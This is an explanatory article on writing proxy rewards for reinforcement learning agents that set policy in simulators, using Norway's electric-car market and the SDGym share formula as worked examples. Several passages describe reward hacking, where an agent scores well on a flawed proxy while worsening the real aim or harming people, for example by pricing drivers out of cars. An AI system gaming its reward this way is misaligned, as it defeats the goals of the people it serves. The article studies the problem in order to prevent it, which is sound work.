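# Specifying proxy rewards for reinforcement learning in policy simulators

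## Policy simulators, reinforcement learning and rewards that stand in for an aim

A policy simulator is a computer model of a social, economic or environmental system in which policymakers can try out measures before adopting them. Economists use such models to compare taxes, epidemiologists to compare lockdowns, and energy planners to compare subsidies. Traditionally, an analyst searches for a good policy by hand, running the model, looking at the curves it produces, changing a setting and running it again. More recently, researchers have automated this search with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward. Someone has to write a formula for the reward, and the formula rarely covers everything the policymaker wants, so the agent maximises a stand-in, known as a proxy reward.

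### Two kinds of policy simulator

A system dynamics model describes a society in aggregate. *SDGym* (Klu, Sethi and colleagues, 2023) describes its main parts as stocks, flows and feedback loops. A stock is something that accumulates, such as the petrol cars in use in a country. A flow is the rate at which a stock changes, such as the number of cars bought or scrapped per year. A feedback loop is a closed chain of causes. Some loops reinforce a change, as when more electric cars attract more charging stations, which in turn attract more buyers of electric cars. Others balance it, as when a growing number of cars means that more wear out each year, which holds the total down. Klu and colleagues used a model of this type to follow the Norwegian car market over ten years under measures such as a tax exemption for electric cars.

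An agent-based model simulates individual people, households or firms, each with its own traits and way of deciding, and adds up the results to get society-wide figures. In *Neetyabhas*, Venugopalan, Deshkar and colleagues (2026) simulated an epidemic among 1,000 people who decide for themselves whether to wear a mask, get vaccinated or go shopping, while a policymaker imposes lockdowns and mask mandates. The "agents" in the method's name are these simulated people. The program that plays the government is separate, although in some models both learn. In the AI Economist, a tax simulator that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes, simulated workers learn to do as well as they can for themselves after tax, and a planner learns which tax schedule to impose on them.

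The choice between a system dynamics model and an agent-based model affects which rewards are possible, because a reward can use only what the simulator tracks. A system dynamics model with a single stock of petrol cars does not track who owns them, so no reward built on it can reflect whether a tax falls mainly on poor households. An agent-based model can include that information, but requires many more assumptions about how individuals behave.

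### The reinforcement learning loop

For example, an agent in a simulator might play a government that sets a tax on petrol cars once a year. At the start of each simulated year, the agent receives the state, which consists of the current values of the state variables. These are the quantities the simulator tracks over time, such as petrol cars in use, electric cars in use and the price of fuel. The agent then chooses an action, which is the level of the tax, and the simulator simulates the year, as households buy cars, scrap them or wait. At the end of the year, the agent receives the next state and a reward computed from the state variables, then chooses again. After ten years, the simulator resets and the agent starts a new run. Throughout, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to favour actions that led to more reward.

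The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), reduces every such problem to three signals: state, action and reward. A state can be a long list of readings, and an action can combine several settings. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* notes that the reward is always a single number.

The agent learns a strategy, which is a rule for picking an action in each situation. Reinforcement learning papers call this rule a "policy", which is easy to confuse with a government policy. A tax of €2,000 per petrol car is a government policy, while a strategy might be to raise the tax by €500 in any year when petrol cars still make up more than half of all cars. This strategy may produce a different series of taxes each time the simulation runs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Solar PV Policy Design under Uncertainty* (2026), for example, the trained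 agent raised support for solar panels when adoption needed a stronger push and held it steady once adoption had picked up.

The agent judges a strategy by its return, the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that papers write as γ, sets how much less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Where the simulation involves chance, the agent maximises the expected return, meaning the average over many possible runs.

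The discount factor γ can change which tax an agent learns to set, even when the simulator and the reward stay the same. In an invented example, the reward is the exhaust emissions avoided in a year, in thousands of tonnes, compared with a run without the tax. A tax that starts low and climbs gives rewards of 2, 4 and 6 over three years. One that starts high and then falls, because drivers protest, gives 5, 4 and 2. At γ = 0.9 the climbing tax has the higher return, 10.46 against 10.22. At γ = 0.5 its return is lower, 5.5 against 7.5.

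The discount also applies per step, however long a step is. Klu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 with ten steps per simulated year. This compounds to about 0.90 a year, so a reward ten years away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.

### The real aim and its stand-in

Sutton and Barto's framework rests on what they call the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Even if this is right, it implies only that a suitable number exists, and is little help to a ministry in finding it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses chess to illustrate the danger of choosing the wrong number. A program should be rewarded only for winning, because one rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

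Suppose a transport ministry wants cleaner city air. That is its real aim, meaning what the policymaker wants to happen, whether or not the simulator measures it. The simulator tracks cars but not air quality, so a programmer writes a proxy reward, the number the agent learns to maximise, that is higher when sales of new petrol cars are lower. The agent finds that a very heavy tax on new petrol cars brings sales close to zero. Owners respond by keeping their old, dirtier cars for years longer, and the air gets worse even though the software works exactly as written. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy reward through behaviour that does badly on the real aim.

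To detect this in an experiment, researchers write a second formula, called the true reward, and use it to score the agent but not to train it. Here the true reward might be total exhaust emissions, taking each car's age into account. Total exhaust is more closely related to clean air than car sales are, but despite its name, the true reward is still a formula that somebody chose, and it can also miss part of the real aim.

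The real aim is often too vague to compute, so training uses a proxy reward instead. The planner in the AI Economist is supposed to raise social welfare, and *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), which uses the same simulator, scores results by multiplying a measure of equality by a measure of productivity. Other definitions of social welfare are just as defensible, and the choice affects how large an improvement appears. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that in one small version of the AI Economist, the learned tax schedule beat a standard formula from tax economics by 12% on the product of equality and productivity and by 8% on utilitarian welfare.

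Other aims are clear enough but hard to measure. A government fighting an epidemic cares about all infections but sees only those that testing finds. A simulator can supply the exact count, but a government without that count can't use a strategy that relies on it. Venugopalan and colleagues therefore add errors to the figures for infections, hospital cases and people below the poverty line before their simulated policymaker receives them.

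Other aims have no corresponding variable in the model. In the same epidemic simulator, younger people go to school and can be locked down at home, but no module tracks how much they learn. A reward computed from this simulator therefore does not penalize lost learning, however much the policymaker cares about it.

For reasons like these, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) recommends thinking of a reward function as a proxy for the objective rather than as the objective itself. Rewards are still worth using, since some proxies are very good, but whoever writes one should be able to say what it leaves out.

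### Goodhart's law

Economists ran into the same difficulty half a century ago. Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so in the early 1970s many of them adopted targets for the money supply. The money supply has several definitions, and each country tended to pick the one that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 could explain part of this, but the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls noticing, in *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

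Goodhart presented *Problems of monetary management* (1975) at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. He said that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a joke with some limited evidence behind it, and was surprised when social scientists treated it as a law.

Goodhart's law concerns genuine regularities, not flukes in the data. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding ring sales, which might well predict the number of births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would mostly get weddings without rings, and some births without weddings. The regularity held because of customs that people were free to drop once the government restricted sales.

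The wording most people now quote, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the auditing of British universities. Strathern drew on a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin, which had already extended Goodhart's remark from monetary statistics to measures of any kind. Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it is also stronger, because read literally it allows no exceptions, whereas Goodhart described a tendency.

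Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, independently reached a similar conclusion, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) puts him before Goodhart. Campbell's law holds that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a teaching experiment in Texarkana, in the United States, where contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on a test and taught the pupils the answers to questions on it. The scores stopped measuring education, and the education itself suffered. Campbell's law includes this second effect, which Goodhart's wording leaves out.

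### Why an optimising agent strains a proxy more than an analyst does

In the cases that Goodhart and Campbell had in mind, people react to the target. Hennessy and Goodhart's *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023) likewise studies people who manipulate their own data because they know how a statistical model will score them. In a policy simulator, the car buyers react to the tax, but they have no information about the formula that scores the agent and cannot manipulate the data. The proxy can instead become a poor measure of the aim because the agent searches for policies that score well on it.

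If the government in the earlier example can choose among five tax levels each year for ten years, it has 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible schedules. An analyst might compare five of them. A learning algorithm also tries only some of them, but it uses the rewards from each run to move towards schedules that score higher.

A schedule can score well because it makes the air cleaner or because the proxy overstates its benefit. A badly misleading case is fairly unlikely among five sensible scenarios, but there may be many among nearly ten million, and a search for the highest score tends to find them. Karwowski and colleagues describe a flawed proxy as one that is correlated with the true objective over some range of strategies but not everywhere. The analyst's scenarios mostly fall inside that range because they come from experience and past practice, but nothing keeps the agent inside it if the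 score is higher elsewhere.

The analyst also looks at more than the score. Klu and colleagues note that people who use system dynamics models can work without a precise objective and look at stability and patterns of behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning needs an explicit objective. An analyst who saw the number of fifteen-year-old cars rising would question whether falling sales were a good result. The agent may receive the same number as part of the state, but if the reward doesn't depend on it, the agent will use it only to raise the score.

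Agents also have finer control than analysts. Analysts mostly change a model's starting conditions and watch what follows, perhaps pausing the run a few times. The agent in *SDGym*, which was rewarded when the electric share of all cars rose, could adjust nine variables every 1.2 months for ten simulated years. This allows combinations and timings, including good ones, that no analyst would think to try.

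This power is the reason for using an agent, and if the proxy is faithful, more searching finds better policies. Analysts can also go wrong, for example by picking the scenario that suits the minister. Not every trained agent is a strong optimiser. After 100 simulated runs, the agent that Klu and colleagues trained did better than an untrained one, but not consistently. An agent that weak may never find the flaws in its reward, so a proxy that looked harmless in a short trial can still fail after longer training.

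## Choosing what to measure: electric cars and petrol cars in Norway

The designer of a proxy reward must first choose what to measure. This involves stating the real aim as a quantity, listing measures that might stand in for it, and then checking on real data whether they move with it. Norway makes a good worked example. It has more electric vehicles per person than any other country, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Transport's *Norway is electric* (2025), and it publishes detailed figures on cars, fuel and emissions. Klu and colleagues also simulated Norway's car market, with a reward for a rising electric share.

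### Stating the aim as a quantity

Norway has supported electric cars since the 1990s. *With great power (prices) comes great tail pipe emissions?* (2023) recounts that electric cars used toll roads, ferries and municipal parking for free from 1997 to 2017, while high registration fees on other cars made electric ones cheaper to buy. The immediate purpose was to get more electric cars onto the road. A government may want this for the climate, for cleaner city air or for quieter streets, and each of these goals needs a different measure.

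If the aim is to protect the climate, one way to measure it is by the tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) that cars in Norway emit from their exhausts each year. This specifies the unit, place and period, and makes it easier to see what the measure leaves out. *Electric Vehicles, Tax incentives and Emissions* (Camara, Holtsmark and Misch, 2021) estimates the reduction in exhaust emissions from electric cars and lists several omissions, including emissions from making the cars, particles from tyre wear, and the possibility that electricity used by Norwegian cars would otherwise have been exported and replaced dirtier power abroad.

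The same definition could be a bad one in another country. Nearly all of Norway's electricity comes from hydropower, so charging a car there causes few emissions. Holtsmark and Skonhoft (2014), in *The Norwegian support and subsidy policy of electric cars*, calculated that a Nissan Leaf running on coal power caused about 211 grams of CO2 per kilometre, against 110 for a Toyota Prius running on petrol. A government whose electricity came mostly from coal would have to include power station emissions in the quantity it measured, or its agent could raise total emissions while appearing to cut them.

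### The candidates

Tax breaks affect exhaust emissions only indirectly. They change which new cars people buy, which gradually changes the mix of cars in use. Emissions then depend on how far people drive each car and how much fuel it burns. Most of these steps have a published measure.

| Measure | 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric share of new car sales | 95.9% | up from 88.9% |
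| Electric cars in use | 945,185 | +19.8% |
| Electric share of cars in use | 32.1% | up from about 27.3% |
| Other cars in use | 1,999,218 | about −4.8% |
| Fuel sold for road traffic | 3,182 million litres | −8.1% |
| Greenhouse gases from road traffic | 7.1 million tonnes | −8.1% |

The car counts come from *Registered vehicles*, the fuel figures from *Sales of petroleum products and liquid biofuels*, and the emissions figures from *Emissions to air* (2026), all published by Statistics Norway, the national statistics office. The shares of new sales are Norwegian Road Federation figures reported in Daily Sabah's *Electric vehicles take record 96% share of Norway car market in 2025*. The changes marked "about" follow from the published totals and growth rates.

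Even a simple count of cars depends on definitions. At the end of 2025, Norway had 677,625 petrol cars and 950,404 diesel cars. A count of petrol cars alone would miss the larger group, and a switch from petrol to diesel would look like an improvement. Another 208,467 cars were plug-in hybrids, which can run on either electricity or fuel. Counting them as electric would raise the electric share of the same fleet from 32.1% to 39.2%.

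Fuel and emissions are closest to the aim, but the published totals cover lorries, vans and buses as well as cars. They are also nearly the same data, because Statistics Norway calculates emissions rather than measuring exhaust gases. It multiplies an activity, such as the amount of fuel used, by an emission factor, the amount of gas per unit of that activity. Both figures fell by 8.1%, but this agreement is therefore weak evidence that either is right. For cars alone, an analyst could start from Statistics Norway's *Road traffic volumes* (2026), which has kilometres driven by type of vehicle and fuel for every year since 2005.

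In 2025, every measure in the table moved in the direction a climate minister would want. One such year is a weak test of whether one measure can stand in for another. A longer period of steady change is not much better, because any two steady trends will look related. Periods when some measures improved and others did not are more useful.

### New sales, cars in use and fuel

According to the sales figures in Holtsmark and Skonhoft, Norwegians bought 1,996 electric cars in 2011 and 7,882 in 2013, so the electric share of new sales nearly quadrupled. A reward based on that share would have risen sharply, even though annual sales of conventional cars also rose, from 138,345 to 142,151.

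The gap between electric cars' share of sales and their share of the fleet is larger and more lasting. According to *With great power (prices) comes great tail pipe emissions?*, by mid-2022 about 70% of new cars were electric, but only about 18% of cars in use were. In 2025 the figures were 95.9% and 32.1%. New cars are a flow into the stock of cars in use, which turns over slowly. Norwegians registered a record 179,549 new cars in 2025, but these made up only 6% of the cars in use at the end of the year. Cars scrapped that year were 19 years old on average.

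Rousseau (2025) found a similar lag in emissions per kilometre from making and driving cars. Between 2000 and 2023, these emissions fell by 49% for newly registered cars but by only 8% for the average car in use.

The share of sales can also rise by at most another 4.1 percentage points, while about two million cars that are not fully electric remain in use. Their number fell by about 101,000 in 2025, and at that pace they would take some 20 years to disappear. An agent with a reward based on the share of sales would get almost no extra reward for getting rid of them faster.

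Fuel sales were also slow to respond. Rystad Energy's *Mystery solved*, a consultancy's analysis of figures up to 2023, found that demand for road fuel had not yet fallen as electric car sales would suggest, and attributed this largely to heavy vehicles, especially lorries. Fuel sales then fell by 8.1% in 2025, and in October 2026 they were 10.3% lower than a year earlier. An analyst might have concluded in 2023 that the two measures were unrelated, or from the 2025 figures alone that they moved together. The comparison has to cover many years because the stock of cars changes so slowly.

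### Whether electric cars replaced other cars

Adding electric cars cuts exhaust emissions only if people drive their other cars less, and the surest way to achieve that is to take those cars off the road. The published totals allow a first estimate of how many have gone. At the end of 2025, Statistics Norway counted 2,944,403 private cars, 4.3% more than in 2020. Of these, 945,185 were electric, 178% more than in 2020. Dividing the total for all cars by 1.043 and the total for electric cars by 2.78 gives the 2020 figures.

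| | End of 2020 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 340,000 | 945,000 | +605,000 |
| Other cars | 2,483,000 | 1,999,000 | −484,000 |
| All cars | 2,823,000 | 2,944,000 | +121,000 |

For every five electric cars that Norway added, then, the number of other cars fell by four and the total grew by one.

The electric share of the fleet is a poor guide to this. It rose from 12.0% to 32.1% over the five years, but it would still have reached 27.6% if the 605,000 electric cars had been added without any other car leaving the fleet. More than three-quarters of the increase would have happened with as many petrol and diesel cars on the road as before.

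The totals also do not show whether electric cars caused the fall in the number of other cars. That depends on how many cars Norwegians would have owned without electric cars, which nobody can observe. If the fleet would have grown by 4.3% anyway, perhaps because the population was growing, every added electric car replaced another car. If the fleet would have stayed at its 2020 size, one in five of the added electric cars was an extra car. If it would have shrunk, the proportion of extra cars was higher.

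The one-in-five ratio is not stable either. In 2025, Norway added about 156,000 electric cars and lost about 101,000 others, so the total grew by one car for roughly every three electric cars added. The European Alternative Fuels Observatory's *Norway Hits 98% EV Share as Europe Enters 2026 Policy Era* (2026) reports that buyers hurried to register electric cars before new VAT rules took effect on 1 January 2026, which may partly explain the higher ratio.

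A car does not necessarily stop emitting CO2 when it leaves the Norwegian fleet, either. The number of private cars scrapped each year fell from 115,882 in 2020 to 79,073 in 2025. New registrations in 2025 exceeded scrapped cars by about 100,000, but the fleet grew by only about 55,000, so about 45,000 cars must have left the count without being scrapped. Some may be standing unused, because Statistics Norway counts only cars with number plates on at the end of the year. Owners may have sold others abroad, where the cars go on emitting CO2.

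### Evidence from households

Studies of individual households can give better evidence of cause and effect. Camara and colleagues combined Norway's car register with tax records for 2010 to 2018. They calculated each household's yearly driving emissions from the distance it drove each car and the car's CO2 per kilometre. They then compared emissions within the same household as its number of electric cars changed, controlling for income, household size and anything that affected the whole municipality in a given year. Each additional electric car was associated with a drop of 1.17 tonnes of CO2 a year, about half the average car-owning household's driving emissions.

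This average combines very different cases. The drop was 2.18 tonnes per electric car in households that owned only electric cars, but 0.63 tonnes in those that also kept a conventional car. Most households with an electric car also had a conventional one, and only 37% did not in 2018.

Camara and colleagues also distinguished between adding a car and replacing one. When a household's number of conventional cars stayed the same, an extra electric car was associated with a drop of only 87 kilograms a year. When the electric car replaced a conventional one, the drop was about 1,990 kilograms. The overall average of 1,170 is about 57% of the way from the first figure to the second, which implies that each extra electric car was associated with about 0.57 fewer conventional cars in the household.

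The drop in emissions also varies with which car is replaced. Replacing a car from the fifth with the highest annual emissions was associated with a drop of 3.8 tonnes a year, compared with about 0.75 tonnes for a car from the lowest fifth. Both replacements change a simple count of conventional cars by the same amount.

These estimates follow the same household over time, which removes fixed differences between households, such as a lasting preference for driving less, but not the effects of changes that happen at the same time as the purchase. Someone who buys an electric car after moving further from work may drive more because of the longer commute. Camara and colleagues also point out that a household's savings become national savings only if the replaced car is scrapped instead of passed on to another driver.

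*Local Incentives and Electric Vehicle Adoption* (Halse, Hauge and colleagues, 2022) started from a policy, the exemption of electric cars from road tolls, instead of a purchase. The exemption saved more money for people who passed a toll gate on the way to work. The study compared households in the same neighbourhood whose members worked in different places and therefore faced different tolls. It also allowed for differences between the neighbourhoods where people worked.

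In 2015–2017, an extra toll of 10 kroner (about one US dollar) per trip raised the share of couples with an electric car by 1.4 percentage points. Among couples with no tolls or bus lanes on their commute, the share was 3.9%. For every 1,000 couples, the extra toll led to 14 more with an electric car, 18 fewer conventional cars and about 3 fewer cars in all.

On these numbers, electric cars fully replaced conventional ones. But the toll makes conventional cars more expensive to run, which would discourage people from owning them even if there were no electric cars to buy. To separate the effect of the toll from that of the exemption, Halse and colleagues repeated the analysis for 2008 to 2010, before the major manufacturers were selling electric cars. In those years, tolls had a weaker effect on conventional cars but cut the total number of cars about twice as much. The exemption therefore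 seems to have both sped up the removal of conventional cars and added electric cars that people would not otherwise have owned. The comparison is only suggestive, because other things may have changed between the two periods.

In the journal version of the study, Halse, Hauge and colleagues (2025) still find that the rise in electric cars and the fall in conventional ones offset each other on average, but that tolls increased the total number of cars among the richest households.

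The two studies address different questions, so their replacement rates need not match. Tolls could also plausibly produce more replacement, because drivers who keep the old car for the commute pay every working day, whereas a tax break on buying an electric car gives the owner no reason to get rid of the old one. If so, the number of conventional cars that leave the road for each new electric car depends on which policy prompted the purchase. A measure that tracked the aim well under Norway's past mix of tolls and tax breaks may therefore track it badly if an agent trained to set policy chooses a different mix.

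Other research also points to extra cars and driving. *The impact of battery electric vehicles on vehicle purchase and driving behavior* (Bauer, 2018) surveyed several thousand new car buyers in Norway and found that those who chose electric cars were less likely to sell an older car. *An assessment of electric vehicle incentives in urban areas* (Johansen, Madslien and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the evidence on Norwegian cities and concluded that the incentives had most likely increased both car ownership and car use.

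The most recent estimate comes from the Netherlands. *Electric vehicle adoption and travel mode choices* (Dimitropoulos, Carr and colleagues, 2025) compared the trips of people who drove electric cars with those of people who would soon switch to one. Switching to an electric car substantially increased the distance people drove, especially at weekends and in cities. The study found no evidence that they walked, cycled or used public transport less, although its estimates for public transport were imprecise.

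For a government that cares only about exhaust emissions and has clean electricity, extra kilometres in electric cars do little harm. For one that also cares about congestion or accidents, they count against the policy. Whether a rise in electric cars is good therefore depends on the aim, so the aim has to be chosen before the measure.

### A test for any measure

A quick way to test a candidate measure is to look for a way it could improve while the real aim does not. Here the aim is lower exhaust emissions from cars. The number of electric cars in use and their share of the fleet can both rise because households buy them as second cars and keep driving the first. The electric share of new sales can rise while drivers hold on to old petrol cars, as under the transport ministry's tax in the earlier example. The number of petrol and diesel cars can fall because people give up cars they hardly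 drove, while the most polluting cars stay on the road. That could matter a lot, since Camara and colleagues found that 5% of cars produced 15% of all car emissions.

Even fuel sales and official emissions can be misleading. A high fuel tax could lead drivers near the border to fill up in Sweden, which would reduce fuel sales in Norway even if nobody drove less. Official emissions would probably fall too, because Statistics Norway assumes that fuel bought abroad and used in Norway roughly balances fuel bought in Norway and used abroad.

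Every candidate fails, so the choice should depend on how easily the agent could cause the failure with the policies it controls. An agent that sets subsidies for electric cars can easily encourage households to buy second cars, so its reward should not be based on the number or share of electric cars. If the agent does not control fuel taxes, it can do little to send drivers across the border to buy fuel, and fuel burned by cars would be a fairly safe choice. If the simulator does not track fuel, the next best candidate is the number of petrol and diesel cars in use, preferably weighted by distance driven.

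## Writing the reward from the simulator's variables

Once designers have chosen a measure, they have to write it as a formula that the simulator can compute at every step. The simulator often has no variable for the measure, so they build it from other variables. The electric-car experiment in *SDGym* is a good example because its formula is short enough that readers can calculate by hand how much the agent gains from each change in the car fleet.

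### From a number of cars to a share

SDGym is a free software library that turns an existing system dynamics model into a training environment for reinforcement learning. The user supplies the model file and a few settings, such as which variables the agent can change and how long a run lasts. Each built-in reward is based on a single model variable. For any other reward, the user writes a custom function. Klu and colleagues recommend doing this even for simple rewards when the quantity is missing from the model and the user can't edit the model.

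The library's demonstration uses a model of Norway's car market from *Electric Vehicles Popularity in Norway* by Orliuk and Yermolova (2019), two students in Kyiv. The model includes car taxes and prices, fuel and electricity costs, oil production, charging stations and how long cars last.

Klu and colleagues' first objective was to get more electric cars onto the road, in line with past Norwegian policy. Orliuk and Yermolova describe an early government plan to reach 50,000 electric cars, and observe that ordinary cars did not disappear despite the tax breaks for electric ones. Klu and colleagues then changed the objective to increasing the electric share of all cars, because the practical aim was also to have fewer petrol cars.

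No variable in the model held this share, so they wrote a custom function:

f = 100 × E / (E + P)

Here E and P are the numbers of electric and petrol cars in use. The reward at each step is the rise in the share f since the previous step, so the undiscounted rewards over a run add up to the total rise in f.

This was an improvement on counting electric cars, since a count gives the agent no reward for removing a petrol car. Most custom rewards are likewise meant to cover more than one thing the policymaker cares about. The reward in *Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Solar PV Policy Design under Uncertainty*, for instance, is a weighted sum that rises with the adoption of solar panels and falls with public cost and policy changes. But a variable can be included in the formula and still have little effect on the score.

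### Training the agent

Klu and colleagues trained their agent with D4PG, an algorithm suited to actions that are amounts, such as a price, rather than choices from a short list. D4PG trains one neural network to pick actions and another to predict their returns, and adjusts the first network towards actions with higher predicted returns. Random noise added to the actions makes the agent try settings it would not otherwise pick.

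Training lasted 100 simulated ten-year runs, or about 10,000 decisions. (Klu and colleagues put the length of a run at 1,000 steps, but ten years in steps of 0.1 years make 100.)

Klu and colleagues' trained agent outperformed an untrained agent with the same network design, but not consistently. They attributed the inconsistency to the short training and expected consistent gains with more training and tuning. They also saw the trained agent adjust its settings during a run.

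An untrained agent is easy to beat because its network sets taxes and prices more or less arbitrarily. Beating it suggests that the trained agent learned something about raising the share. To tell whether its policy was good, Klu and colleagues would have needed to compare it with stronger alternatives, such as the model running without any intervention or the taxes that Norway actually adopted.

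Even beating those would not show that the share was the right thing to reward. A direct test would train one agent on the share and others on rival rewards, such as the fall in petrol cars, and compare the effects on both kinds of car. Klu and colleagues did not run this test. They presented the experiment as a proof of concept and warned that its actions and rewards were simplistic and not meant for practical use. They considered it critical that subject-matter experts work with the modellers on any practical application.

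### What the share formula rewards

A designer does not need to train more agents to calculate what the share formula rewards. For small changes, adding one electric car raises f by about 100 × P / (E + P)², and removing one petrol car raises it by about 100 × E / (E + P)². Removing a petrol car therefore raises f about E/P times as much as adding an electric car.

Take an invented country with 100,000 electric cars and 900,000 petrol cars, so that E/P is one-ninth. At this point, the agent would have to remove about nine petrol cars to gain as much as it would from adding one electric car. Larger changes follow the same pattern:

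| Outcome | Electric cars (thousands) | Petrol cars (thousands) | Electric share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |
| Add 100,000 electric cars | 200 | 900 | 18.2% |
| Remove 100,000 petrol cars | 100 | 800 | 11.1% |
| Swap 100,000 petrol cars for electric ones | 200 | 800 | 20.0% |
| Growth in both | 300 | 1,000 | 23.1% |

Adding 100,000 electric cars raises the electric share by 8.2 percentage points, while removing 100,000 petrol cars raises it by only 1.1. To reach a share of 20%, the agent could replace 100,000 petrol cars with electric ones, add 125,000 electric cars, or remove 500,000 petrol cars, which is more than half of the petrol cars on the road.

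The outcome with the highest share in the table has more petrol cars than at the start. The share rises whenever electric cars grow by a larger percentage than petrol cars, even if both grow. When electric cars increase from 100,000 to 300,000, the share stays above its starting value of 10% as long as there are fewer than 2.7 million petrol cars.

This matters most for policies that affect both kinds of car at once. Suppose a cut in sales tax on all cars put eight more petrol cars on the road for every extra electric one. The cut would still raise the electric share slightly from its starting point, so the agent would be rewarded for making it.

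The value of removing a petrol car, relative to adding an electric one, also rises with the share, and the two are equal only at a share of 50%. At Norway's share of about 32% at the end of 2025, removing a petrol or diesel car would be worth a little under half as much as adding an electric one. At a share of 90%, it would be worth nine times as much.

The formula therefore gives the agent the least reason to remove petrol cars when there are the most of them. The opposite would make more sense for the climate, because taking a car off the road in the first year of a ten-year run can avoid up to ten years of its exhaust emissions, compared with at most one year if it is removed in the last.

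The share works well if the total number of cars is fixed, because it can then rise only if the number of petrol cars falls. Norway's fleet has grown only slowly, but an agent that controls car prices and taxes may be able to change its size much more.

### Other formulas for the same aim

The simplest alternative is a reward of −P, where P is the number of petrol cars. The agent gains the same amount for each petrol car removed, however many electric cars there are, and its reward falls under the growth outcome in the table. P also has to include diesel cars, because they increased by 1.4% in 2017 while petrol cars fell by 4.7%, according to Statistics Norway's *Over 140 000 electric cars in Norway*.

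A bigger problem with −P is that the agent gets just as much reward when people lose their cars and get nothing in return. Suppose a very heavy tax makes 400,000 people give up their petrol cars, and none of them can afford an electric one. Many of them may have no other way to get to work. The number of petrol cars falls to 500,000, and the agent gains four times as much reward as it would from swapping 100,000 petrol cars for electric ones.

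The share formula offers some protection against this. With 100,000 electric and 500,000 petrol cars, the share is 16.7%, lower than the 20% from the swap. Because the formula gives little reward for removing petrol cars, it is a weak incentive to clean up the fleet, but it also limits how much the agent gains by taking people's cars away.

A second alternative is to reward the agent for cutting cars' fuel use. This is closer to the climate aim, but the simulator must track that fuel use or the resulting emissions, as some models do. For example, *When is the right time for Norway to start taxing electric vehicles*, another system dynamics study, compares tax scenarios by avoided carbon emissions as well as by market share and government spending.

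A designer could also calculate fuel use in a custom function, by multiplying the number of petrol cars by the distance each one covers and the fuel it burns per kilometre. But if the model treats distance and fuel economy as constants, the result is P multiplied by a fixed number, and an agent rewarded for cutting fuel use will behave like one rewarded with −P. The fuel formula gives the agent a different incentive only if the simulated drivers can change how far they drive or how efficient their cars are.

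If they can, the agent can also score well by making people drive less. Suppose the 900,000 petrol cars each burn 800 litres a year, for a total of 720 million litres. A fuel tax that makes every owner drive 20% less saves 144 million litres, as much as taking 180,000 cars off the road. The formula counts only litres, so it doesn't distinguish any lost trips that people hardly miss from lost journeys to work or to hospital.

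A third option is to keep the share but add a cap on petrol cars, for instance by giving the agent a penalty whenever P is above 900,000. This rules out the growth outcome only if the penalty is larger than 3.1 percentage points, because growth gives a share that much higher than the swap.

Below the cap, the agent still has the incentives of the plain share formula. Adding 200,000 electric cars without removing any petrol cars gives a share of 25%, compared with 20% from the swap. The agent may therefore add many electric second cars while the number of petrol cars stays at the limit. A cap that falls every year would reduce the number of petrol cars, but the agent could meet it by pricing people out of driving.

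Combining −P with a minimum for the total number of cars deals with this more directly. If the total must stay at one million or more, the agent in the example can remove a petrol car only if it adds an electric one. But the agent then gets no credit when people give up their cars willingly, for example because a new tram line opens. A minimum based on how many people can get to work would be better, but few car-market models are likely to track that number.

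### Checking a formula against a ranking of outcomes

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose a way to compare imperfect reward formulas without any training. The designer takes two outcomes, one of which people would agree is better, and calculates whether each formula gives that one the higher score.

Knox and colleagues applied this to published rewards for self-driving cars. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could estimate the scores for nine of the rewards, and seven of those gave the crash a higher score.

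They also calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17. The ratio E/P allows a similar check for the car fleet. Ministers could probably say whether they would accept eight more petrol cars for one more electric car, though few could say whether f is a good formula.

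Designers seem to do such calculations rarely. Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed their rewards, and all eight teams that answered had used trial and error, adjusting the formula until the agent behaved acceptably. Tuning the reward this way risks fitting it to one algorithm and one length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer than the ones used for tuning.

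A comparison of two outcomes can reveal a flaw, but it does not measure how well a formula matches someone's preferences overall. For this, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, developed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of simulated runs, and the designer checks, for each pair of runs, whether the reward puts them in the same order. If C is the number of pairs on which the two agree and D the number on which they disagree, the coefficient is:

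(C − D) / √((C + D + X)(C + D + Y))

X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if they are opposite.

In the invented car example, suppose a ministry wants fewer petrol cars but does not want to leave many people without transport. It might rank the swap first, then removing 100,000 petrol cars, if public transport can absorb that many people. Adding 100,000 electric cars might rank third, and growth in both kinds fourth. The heavy tax that leaves 400,000 people without a car would come last.

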